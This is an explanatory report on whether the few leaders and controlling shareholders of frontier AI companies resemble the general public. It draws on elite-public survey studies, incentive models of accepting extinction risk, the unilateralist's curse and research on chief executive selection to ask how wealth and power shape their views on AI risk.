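# Whether the people who direct AI development resemble the general population, and how wealth and power affect their views on AI risk

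## Who directs AI development, and what it means to take the public as a baseline

A few dozen people decide how fast companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and what precautions they take. These AI decision-makers are the leaders, controlling founders, directors and major investors of the frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable models of their time), and the officials who could stop them. In the United States, the frontier companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company, xAI, in 2026. Forecasters often assume, usually without saying so, either that these people know and want roughly what other adults do or that they do not. The evidence on this question is scattered across surveys, psychology experiments, economics and company filings.

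### Who can order, delay or cancel

Training an AI model can occupy a large data centre for months. The chief executive normally has the authority to start, postpone or cancel both the training and the release of the finished model. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board, so whoever holds most of the votes has final authority, at least formally. At most of the frontier companies, one person or a handful of people hold most of the votes.

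Musk has the firmest control. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, and he owns nearly all of a class of shares that carries ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public carry one. That left him with about 82% of the votes after the company went public in June 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Finalizes Blockbuster IPO Price at $135 Per Share, Raises Record $75B*. The other shareholders have almost no way to dismiss him without his support. Musk himself described the danger of such an arrangement in 2025, when he told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough control to steer that company but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Google and Facebook (now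 Meta) gave their founders shares with extra votes years earlier.

Anthropic's seven co-founders share control through Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. Any four of the founders can decide how Founder LLC's share votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Each founder's own stock carries only 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Nobody at Anthropic, including chief executive Dario Amodei, individually has the kind of power Musk has.

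The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). A special share would let the foundation keep that right even if it sold its whole stake, according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, therefore holds his power by appointment. The board dismissed him in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, which shows that staff support for an executive can weaken a board's power to dismiss him.

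The directors tend to have led other large organisations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's directors include Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. OpenAI added the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its board in July 2026, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

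Suppliers have a different kind of power, because no company can train a frontier model without enormous numbers of specialised chips. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the main designer of those chips, and ran it for more than thirty years without a controlling block of votes. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) reported that he resigned as president, chief executive and director on 11 November 2026, and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, took over for the interim. He lost his authority over Nvidia that day but kept a fortune of $133 billion. Musk is also a supplier, through SpaceX. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Anthropic has a similar contract, so two of Musk's competitors now depend partly on his hardware.

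American officials can hurt a company more easily than they can halt its research. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. Such sanctions drive away customers but do not stop a company from training models. *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market listing on record.

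In China the state is more directly involved in these decisions. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money with a hedge fund, controls DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese developers, and Alibaba and other large technology firms run rival programmes. But the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment. Chinese regulators have also overruled powerful founders. In November 2020 they stopped the listing of Jack Ma's payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was to begin.

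### Their wealth, and how else they differ from the public

The table gives fortunes and shares of the shareholder vote for six people. The first four fortunes are Forbes estimates for 1 December 2026, reproduced in InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026). The figure for the Amodei siblings comes from The Irish Times. The shares of the vote at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent, are based on the companies' 2025 proxy statements, which are sent to shareholders before annual meetings.

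| Person | Position | Wealth | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive and chairman, SpaceX | $890 billion | About 82% |
| Larry Page | Co-founder, Google | $244 billion | A little over half, together with Brin |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder, Google | $225 billion | A little over half, together with Page |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | $218 billion | About 61% |
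| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Over $20 billion | One voice of seven in a 50.1% block |
| Daniela Amodei | President and board chair, Anthropic | Over $20 billion | One voice of seven in a 50.1% block |

These are paper fortunes, and they change quickly. Forbes had put Musk's wealth at $816.9 billion on 25 November, according to International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026), so his estimated wealth rose in six days by about three times what an Anthropic founder owns. The Anthropic founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Even so, the group is far richer than most people. The median American household had a net worth of about $193,000 in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, and $20 billion is roughly a hundred thousand times that. Haber's *12 milyarder 4 milyardan fazla insandan zengin! Servetleri 20 trilyon dolara dayandı* (2026) reported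 that the bank UBS counts 3,302 billionaires, or about one in every two and a half million people worldwide.

Wealth is the largest visible difference, but the people who direct AI development also differ from the public in gender, age and location. Eleven people, the six in the table and Anthropic's other five founders, hold the controlling votes at SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic. Ten are men. They range in age from their thirties to 55 (Musk), whereas more than a fifth of American adults are over 65. SpaceX is based in Texas, but all the other frontier companies named above have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, a region with about 2% of the country's people.

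The people who direct AI development vary in their education. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is a professor of theoretical physics, and Page and Brin met as doctoral students in computer science. Zuckerberg dropped out of Harvard, and Altman dropped out of Stanford. Nearly all of them started technical work early, often by way of a famous university. Daniela Amodei is an exception. She began in campaign politics and then worked as a risk manager at the payments company Stripe, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

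The thousands of researchers and engineers around these people are a separate population, and neither group's views can be inferred from the other's. Many researchers are now rich, but few are billionaires. Even among Time magazine's 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, only 11% were billionaires, according to *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can argue, refuse a task or resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and two months later stood outside its headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Coxon could draw a crowd and alarm the public, but had no vote on what Anthropic would train next.

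### Why forecasters need a baseline

If a company's own tests show that its next model is dangerous, whether it stops depends on what the people in charge understand about the danger and what they want. No survey can settle what they understand or want, because there are only a few dozen such people and they seldom fill in questionnaires. They do make public statements, but their audience includes investors, regulators and competitors.

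The gravest risk in dispute is extinction risk, the probability that AI kills all humans. Surveys often include permanent loss of human control in the definition, which can only raise the figure. People in the field usually state the risk as a percentage. This expresses a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count, and it means little without a deadline. Altman said in September 2026 that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", and he cited safety as a reason for not taking OpenAI public that year, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). He was describing a limit on the risk he would accept, not estimating the risk itself. A leader with a strict limit can keep building AI as long as he believes the risk is below it.

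An outsider trying to predict what such a leader will do can start from the general-population baseline, which is the assumption that, without specific evidence to the contrary, AI decision-makers know and want what ordinary adults know and want. The assumption about knowledge covers how AI works, how fast it is improving and what could go wrong. There is also an assumption about incentives, which covers what a person stands to gain or lose and how much they care about money, reputation, family, strangers and staying alive. Either assumption can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a chief executive may understand the technology far better than the public does but fear death just as much.

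A correction adjusts the baseline for a known difference, and it needs a direction and, if possible, a size. People who run AI companies see internal test results that outsiders don't, so the correction for knowledge is upward, though its size is hard to guess. For wealth, even the direction is in dispute. Corrections also overlap because most of these leaders are rich, male and technically trained, so a forecaster who corrects for each trait separately may count the same difference three times.

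Even a perfectly accurate baseline would not let anyone read company behaviour straight off an opinion poll, because the deciders are so few. Imagine, purely for illustration, that one adult in five would press on with a risky training run, and that company leaders are no different. Where one person controls a company, the chance that it presses on is 20%. Where four of seven people must agree, and each judges independently, the chance drops to about 3%. But take five companies with one such person in charge of each, and the chance that at least one presses on is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The number of people who can act alone matters here as much as the average opinion does. (Independence is a generous assumption for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI as a group.)

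Where AI decision-makers really do differ from the general population, it matters how the difference arose. Professional basketball players are taller than other people, and many of them have bad knees. Their height is a selection effect, a difference that existed before they gained the position and helped them gain it. Their bad knees came from playing, and are comparable to an effect of holding power, a difference that the same person would not show without the power. An unusual appetite for risk among AI decision-makers could be of either kind. If it is a selection effect, it will probably outlast the job. If power produces it, anyone who takes over the job may acquire it, even if their appetite for risk was ordinary before.

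### Three views

One view is that AI decision-makers are ordinary people in an unusual position, and that most adults with their job, money and information would act much as they do. Another is that they are unusual people, because those with traits such as ambition or a tolerance for risk are more likely to reach the top. A third is that they are better informed, and that the public would largely agree with them if it knew what they know.

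Two thought experiments would distinguish these views. In the first, a random group of adults learns everything that Altman or Amodei knows about AI. If the leaders are merely better informed, the group should end up sharing their opinions. In the second, a random adult receives a frontier company, the controlling votes and $20 billion. If the leaders' position explains their behavior, the new owner should soon behave like the old one. If the leaders are unusual people, a gap should remain in both cases. Nobody can run either experiment, but surveys of AI researchers roughly approximate the first, and studies of people who gained money or authority by chance roughly approximate the second.

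Leaders may well resemble the public in some traits and not in others. For example, they may have an ordinary wish to survive but unusual confidence. None of the three views settles whether money and authority distort a person's judgement of the risk itself. A leader with an ordinary temperament and very good information could still find it easier to believe that the product is safe when $20 billion depends on it.

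## The view that AI decision-makers are ordinary people in an unusual position

On the simplest of the three views, people like Altman, Amodei and Musk want much the same things as other adults. They want to stay alive, keep their families safe, succeed at work and have people admire them for it. They have heard much the same arguments about AI risk as anyone else who follows the subject. The difference is that they decide whether to train the next frontier model.

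### A king who takes his own vaccine

An AI that killed everyone would also kill its builders and their families and friends. If they keep building AI, it seems natural to infer that they don't expect it to kill them and that wanting to survive will make them careful.

In a long argument on an internet forum, a critic of the AI companies wanted their chief executives to defend their plans in public against serious opponents such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The other person saw no need for that and compared the executives to a king who is tired of watching his subjects die of disease and decides to give everyone a new vaccine. A council of learned people warns that it will kill them all. Other learned people answer the warnings, and the king goes ahead without joining the debate. But he takes the same vaccine as everyone else and will die if he is wrong, which gives him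 a stronger reason to get the chemistry right than a promise to debate his critics would.

The critic granted that a vaccine that killed everyone within a week would not be used for long. But if it harmed one person in ten, or killed only after ten years, and a neighbouring country had offered the king a lucrative deal to use it, the critic argued that he could easily persuade himself the vaccine was good. The critic also complained that a company risking everyone's lives faced no criminal penalties, fines or international sanctions. The companies' defender accepted that the prospect of glory can lead people to rationalise, but doubted that so many staff could be fooling themselves when their own lives were at stake.

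The critic has the stronger argument. A shared fate gives people a reason to avoid whatever they believe is deadly, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs. Accountability means that someone else can examine a decision and block it or punish whoever made it. Airline pilots usually die in the crashes they cause, but regulators still test them regularly because wanting to survive doesn't stop people from making mistakes. The king also shares the danger equally with his subjects but keeps the neighbour's payment for himself, so a large enough payment might make the risk worthwhile to him. Still, the defender's argument makes it very unlikely that the leaders are knowingly heading for near-certain death. It is much weaker evidence that they wouldn't knowingly accept a risk of a few percent.

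The claim about knowledge is easier to support, because the main arguments that AI could kill everyone are public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have warned about the danger for many years, set them out in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they write that nearly all the people running the leading AI companies had seen the arguments beforehand. They say they know this because they spoke to many of these leaders. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Company leaders can see internal test results that outsiders can't, but their basic disagreement with critics is about the public arguments.

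### Experiments on politicians and officials

The controlling owners of AI companies would be hard to recruit for an experiment. Political scientists have had more success recruiting politicians, civil servants and military officers, and have often asked ordinary citizens the same questions to look for elite-public gaps. These are measured differences in beliefs, preferences or responses to an experiment between people in high positions and ordinary citizens.

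In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer pooled the results of paired experiments, in which researchers give leaders and citizens the same scenario, vary one detail at random, and measure how much that detail changes each group's answers. The two groups responded differently, by the usual standard of statistical significance, in 39 of 162 comparisons (24%). That many tests will produce some significant differences by chance, and after Kertzer corrected for this, 19 (12%) remained.

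He also compared how 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public answered 1,504 matched questions in twelve rounds of American foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018. In 2016 the correlation between the two groups' answers was only 0.38, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic make-up, the correlation was at least 0.76 in every round. He concluded that many of the gaps arise because leaders are a different mix of people, not because they are experts.

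Peez, in *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, found something similar during a real crisis. In the winter of 2022–23, 68% of 253 staff in the US executive branch wanted tougher sanctions on Russia, against 55% of 1,004 citizens. The gap shrank when Peez compared the officials with demographically similar citizens. Immigration is an exception. Weakliem (2023) found that leaders have long rated controlling illegal immigration as less important than the public does, and that demographic differences explain only a small part of the gap.

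Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, identified a more serious weakness in Kertzer's finding about experiments. His results survived many of their checks, but only 28 of the treatments clearly changed the public's answers, and only 30 clearly changed the leaders'. If a treatment changes neither group's answers, their responses will match, but the match is not evidence that they think alike. Among the 30 treatments that did change the leaders' answers, the two groups differed on 19, or 63%. That figure probably overstates the true gap, because choosing treatments by their effect on leaders favours those where chance exaggerated the effect. But it does suggest that 12% is too low.

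Guntermann and Lenz found more support for Kertzer's claim about opinions. Among participants who received no treatment, the correlation between leaders' and citizens' answers was 0.87, even without adjusting for demographics. But a correlation does not reflect a constant difference between two groups. If leaders were exactly 20 percentage points more willing than the public to take every risk in a survey, the correlation would still be perfect. For AI, such a difference could matter more than anything else.

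Leaders can also share the public's opinions without realising it. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer and four co-authors found that American foreign policy leaders consistently overestimated how isolationist the public was. A chief executive with ordinary opinions about AI could likewise misjudge what the public would accept.

Politicians might hold similar opinions to the public and still have better judgement, since they have expert advisers and make decisions for a living. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this on sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*. The researchers interviewed several hundred politicians face to face and gave them decision problems about public policy on tablets or laptops, according to *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority,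 2018), an article by two of the researchers. Several thousand citizens answered the same problems online. The table gives the main results, from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Problem | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Put more money into a loan programme that has lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Choose a gamble against a disease, when the options mention lives saved | 41% | 36% |
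| Choose the same gamble, when the options mention lives lost | 80% | 71% |
| Prefer whichever economic plan is labelled as current policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average budget for a community centre that makes a two-year wait worthwhile, instead of $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

The politicians were no more rational than the citizens. Describing identical outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved shifted the politicians' answers by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35. The gap between the two groups was clearly larger than sampling error only on the loan programme. Sheffer and colleagues interpreted that result as a sign that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy, but politicians may instead trust officials more. In the scenario, officials forecast that an extra $100 million would recover the whole shortfall, so anyone who believed them had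 a good reason to vote yes. A larger past loss did not make either group more willing to continue.

The politicians did better at giving consistent answers about the community centre. About half of the citizens contradicted themselves, for example by choosing to wait for $12 million but not for $14 million. Only 30% of the politicians did so, although the presence of an interviewer may have made them concentrate. Most of the results hardly changed when the researchers compared politicians with citizens of the same age and sex.

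None of these studies tested people with anything like Musk's or Zuckerberg's power over a company, and participants had nothing at stake in their answers. Income is one of the ordinary differences that can cause a gap between elites and the public, so adjusting for it removes part of what a forecaster would want to know about billionaires, and no survey contains enough billionaires to adjust for a fortune of $20 billion. Within those limits, the research suggests that a forecaster should use well-off, highly educated people of the leaders' age and sex as a baseline, rather than the average adult, and should not assume that high office by itself makes people think differently or better.

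### Why ordinary people might take the risk anyway

Ordinary people may misuse power. In five experiments, Curtis Bram, a researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, gave local politicians, state legislators and members of the public the chance to entrench their own party's power. The groups were similarly willing to do it.

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued that people with normal values could have good reasons to risk extinction, even though it benefits nobody. Her argument depends on externalities, which are costs of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. In one of her examples, a person can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The person believes that using such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and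 cares about that, but one customer makes very little difference and $9,900 is a lot of money.

Her other example is closer to the position of a chief executive. Someone must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet built. They believe models will become an existential threat at some scale, and they think there is a 1% chance that this model has reached it. They value humanity's future a great deal, but not enormously more than their own career, and calling off the project would badly damage that career.

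Let p be the chance that going ahead causes extinction, V the value the decision-maker places on humanity's future, and c what they would lose by stopping, with V and c both measured in careers. If nothing else matters to them, they go ahead whenever p × V is less than c. Suppose they value humanity's future at ten times their career. A 1% risk then means an expected loss of 0.01 × 10, or a tenth of a career, and they go ahead if they would lose more than that by stopping. If stopping would end their career altogether, they would accept any risk below 10%. Yet a 1% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the externality is that nearly all of those deaths would be other people's.

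V already includes the person's own death and their family's, so the shared-fate argument is a reason to think V is large. It doesn't make V infinite, because people routinely accept small risks of death for money or convenience. The size of V matters, because a parent who valued humanity's future at a thousand careers would give up their whole career to avoid a risk of just over 0.1%. Nobody has measured V for the people who run AI companies, but Grace gave some reasons to expect that many people's V is modest. For instance, they give little of their money to poorer strangers, and many say they don't intrinsically care whether humanity survives in the long run. She also pointed out that in many scenarios the harm would take decades to arrive, though this is a weaker reason for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

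Competition makes the risk easier to accept, because stopping achieves less if a rival will run the same risk anyway. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will, the person in the example removes only a fifth of the 1% risk by stopping, and the expected loss from going ahead falls from a tenth of a career to a fiftieth. Every company can reason this way, even if each would prefer that all of them stopped.

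Leaders who think the danger is large must rely mainly on this second step to justify going ahead. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. If all of that risk came from one leader's decision, and that leader valued humanity's future at ten times their own career, going ahead would carry an expected loss of 1 to 2.5 careers, while stopping would lose them at most one. Someone with those values and beliefs would go ahead only if they thought that others would build the technology anyway, or that success would bring enormous benefits. Musk gave the first justification in June 2025, when he said he had held back on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather take part than watch.

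Grace (2026) has since attacked that reasoning in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that people in a race are not necessarily better off for racing. She imagined a room full of chess champions playing as hard as they can when all the prizes are for checkers, so that playing chess is a poor way to win anything. She also imagined several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city has no good reason to pull in the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling in theirs. If the horses probably contain soldiers, even a completely selfish city should leave its own outside and try to warn the others.

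Her two arguments are compatible because they depend on different beliefs about the horse. People have a selfish reason to hurry if they think it almost certainly holds treasure and their neighbours will never listen. They have no such reason if they think it probably holds soldiers, and the case for hurrying is weaker still if their city's restraint might persuade its neighbours to hold back. So ordinary self-interest could lead a company to race or to stop, depending on what its leaders believe about the technology and their rivals.

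Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, doubt that anyone reasons so carefully. In their supplement they concede that calculations like these contain "a grain of truth", but they put more weight on familiar human failings. One is that people get used to danger. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually discuss double-digit percentage risks from AI. A 10% risk is ten thousand times the engineers' limit. People are also too optimistic about kinds of projects they have never tried before. And they can repeat a belief without feeling it, which Yudkowsky and Soares suspect is true of executives who predict both the end of the world and great companies.

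To show how normal this is, Yudkowsky and Soares list talented people who were harmed by their own work, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer who died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. The list shows that this happens but not how often, because nobody collects stories about dangerous projects that went well. Their discussion of anaesthetists is more persuasive. For more than two decades from the 1950s, anaesthetists lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000, more than a hundred times the later rate. Safety researchers had studied the problem extensively. The profession had apparently got used to a death rate that was good by the standards of other medicine, and it improved only when it adopted a simple set of monitoring practices. Anaesthetists were ordinary, well-meaning professionals, but the comparison explains the behaviour of AI leaders only if the danger is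 as great as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A leader who has read their arguments and sincerely finds them weak may be wrong, but he is not deluded in any of these ways.

### What would count against this view

Many ordinary people might also keep building AI if their careers were at stake, so the leaders' choice to continue is not evidence that they are unusual people. A gap between their opinions and the average adult's is not evidence of this either if it disappears when they are compared with other rich, educated men of their age.

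Suppose researchers gave adults of similar background the AI leaders' information, described what the leaders stood to gain and lose, and asked for the highest extinction risk they would accept. If most refused anything above 0.1% while the leaders accepted 5%, the view would be wrong about what the leaders want. The person would also seem to matter more than the position if new chief executives repeatedly took their companies in sharply different directions under the same pressures. Continuity would be weaker evidence for the importance of the position, because boards tend to choose successors who resemble their predecessors.

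Some evidence points against this view. According to a press account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Google's co-founder Larry Page told Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". If the account is accurate, at least one person with great power over AI does not share the ordinary wish for humans to come first. Leaders of AI companies may also be less typical because of how they came to lead them. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015, anyone who spoke seriously about extinction from AI got puzzled looks. Some people at the time worried that superintelligence would be very difficult to make safe, but OpenAI's founders were not among them.

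## The view that the people who reach these positions are unusual

People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build mostly choose not to start or join AI companies. Investors then decide which founders to back, and few want to back someone who may decide to stop development. Because of these selection effects, the people who end up in charge would tend to be optimistic about AI even if power had never changed anyone's mind.

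The people who lead AI companies could have unusual opinions about AI without having unusual characters. Suppose a thousand ordinary engineers disagree about AI as much as any other thousand people would, and only the fifty most hopeful start companies. Those fifty might be typical in their honesty, temper and love of their children, but their opinions about AI would be more hopeful than most people's. A stronger version of the view is that the leaders' personalities and values are unusual too, but there is less evidence for that.

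### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a wealthy Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a couple of dozen rabbits from England because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin as an example of a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the person who thinks most highly of the step decides for them all, and is likely to have overestimated its value.

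In their model, a project has a true value to humanity, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each company's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so a company is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. Their standard deviation is 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1.

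If the true value is −1, a company goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16%. If five companies judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten companies it is 82%. In general, if N companies judge independently and each has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Every company in this example wants to benefit humanity, and none is biased. But the ones that go ahead believe, on average, that a project worth −1 is worth about +0.5. Their leaders could sincerely say they were doing good. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) treats self-interest and a general bias towards optimism as separate problems that can make matters worse. If all five companies also overestimated the project's value by half a point on average,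 for instance, the chance that at least one went ahead would rise from 58% to 84%.

If the true value were +1, having several companies would be an advantage, because a single company would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, while five independent companies would almost never all hold back. The curse is therefore a reason to discount the optimism of whoever is building AI, but not a reason to think that AI is harmful.

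Bostrom and colleagues admit that many of the advances people now celebrate came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission. However, people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and no one would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone.

### When companies make the same mistakes

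The errors of real AI companies are not independent. Their leaders read the same research, hire one another's staff and mostly work in the same region, so if one company has overlooked a danger, the others may well have overlooked it too. The table shows how shared errors change the example. In its middle column, the correlation between any two companies' errors is 0.5.

| Number of companies | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
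|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

*Chance that at least one company goes ahead with a project whose true value is −1*

Correlated errors make it less likely that at least one company wrongly goes ahead, but more likely that they all do. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly go ahead is about 1 in 10,000. If the errors are identical, it is 16%. Correlation also makes consultation between companies less useful. A binding majority vote among five companies with independent errors would reduce the chance of a mistake from 58% to 3%, but a vote among companies with identical errors would leave it at 16%.

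A sensible company might allow for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious it should be if good and bad projects are equally common and most are close to neutral. With four companies, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 1, instead of above zero. In the worked example, that would cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%.

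Another online essay, *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, argues that people often forget that the curse depends on naive decisions. It describes scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and who judge correctly 75% of the time. If there are fifteen of them, a rational scientist who thinks publication would be good should still publish only about 15% of the time. By my calculation—

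such a scientist might think—the paper should come out, but if nobody else is willing to publish it, the others have probably seen a problem that I missed. This caution reduces the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper from 99% to about 43%, which is a big improvement but still leaves a large risk.

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems, cites evidence that people in fields from AI research to law reason in ways that produce the curse. It also notes that people tend to favour their own ideas, and that those who tolerate more risk are more likely to act alone. The leader of the first company to go ahead may therefore be unusually willing to take risks as well as unusually optimistic.

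AI leaders also have a reason to underestimate the problem. Altman and Amodei see several other companies building the same technology, which can seem to confirm that it is worth building, but they don't see everyone who decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a vote among those able to carry out a project. People who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability, so the vote would be biased towards going ahead.

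Other people usually catch an optimist's mistakes. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). The researcher should pass it on, because later trials exist to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most when there is a small chance of enormous harm, regulation is weak, or the technology is new. He expected all three to be true of future AI.

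### Who becomes a chief executive

The best evidence on how chief executives differ from other people before they get the job comes from the Swedish military, which used to test almost every man in the country at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched the results for 1.3 million men with company records from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men ran a company during those years. Running a company can't have affected their scores as teenagers, so any difference from other men's scores is a selection effect.

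The men took tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed them and gave higher marks for initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a company with assets of more than $1.3 billion had done better than 83% of men on the tests and 92% in the interview. He was also taller than 74% of them. On a weighted combination of all three measures, he was in the top 5%.

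Such people are impressive but not rare. For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred men in lower management had a better combination of scores than the median large-company chief executive. The scores also explained almost none of the differences in how chief executives ran their companies. Founders scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower than the chief executives of companies outside family control, which matters here because founders run or control most frontier AI companies. The study supports adjusting estimates of these people's ability and social confidence modestly upward, but the military didn't test how much risk these men would impose on other people.

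Overconfidence is a more relevant trait. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured it by how chief executives of large American companies handled their stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's income and reputation already depend on the company, so it is usually prudent to cash in options once they are very profitable. Malmendier and Tate classified those who kept holding them as overconfident. The odds of buying another company were 65% higher for these executives. Share prices fell by an average of 0.9% when they announced a deal, compared with 0.1% for other chief executives.

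Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives with one another, so their results don't show that chief executives are more overconfident than the public. They also studied people who already had the job, and success may have made some of them overconfident. Russell Reynolds Associates, a firm that recruits chief executives, surveyed 3,700 executives. According to FM magazine's *The traits that separate CEOs from other leaders* (2013), a willingness to take calculated risks was one of three traits that distinguished the 134 chief executives from the rest. These chief executives also already had the job, so success may have made some of them more willing to take risks.

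### What technology founders believe

Technology founders' views on tax are very different from those usual among the rich. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). They received 691 responses, a rate of 16%, and compared the American respondents with political donors and 1,636 members of the public. A typical respondent was a millionaire who ran a company with about a hundred employees.

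Of these founders and chief executives, 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But 82% also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence. When Broockman and colleagues asked everyone to choose between four combinations of policies, 60% of the technology group chose the one in which the government taxes the wealthy to pay for social programmes but does not regulate business tightly. Only 36% of Democrats, 35% of Republicans and 30% of millionaires in the public sample chose it.

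Technology founders might oppose regulation because doing so is good for their businesses. To test this, the researchers asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and asked others whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise prices on holidays. The founders had no stake in flower sales, but 96% of them thought the flower sellers' increases were fair, close to the 93% who thought Uber's were. Most Democrats and most Republicans among the public thought the flower sellers' increases were unfair. The founders' distinctive opposition to regulation also remained after the researchers adjusted for education, gender, age and income, whereas similar adjustments had removed much of the gap between foreign policy leaders and the public in Kertzer's surveys.

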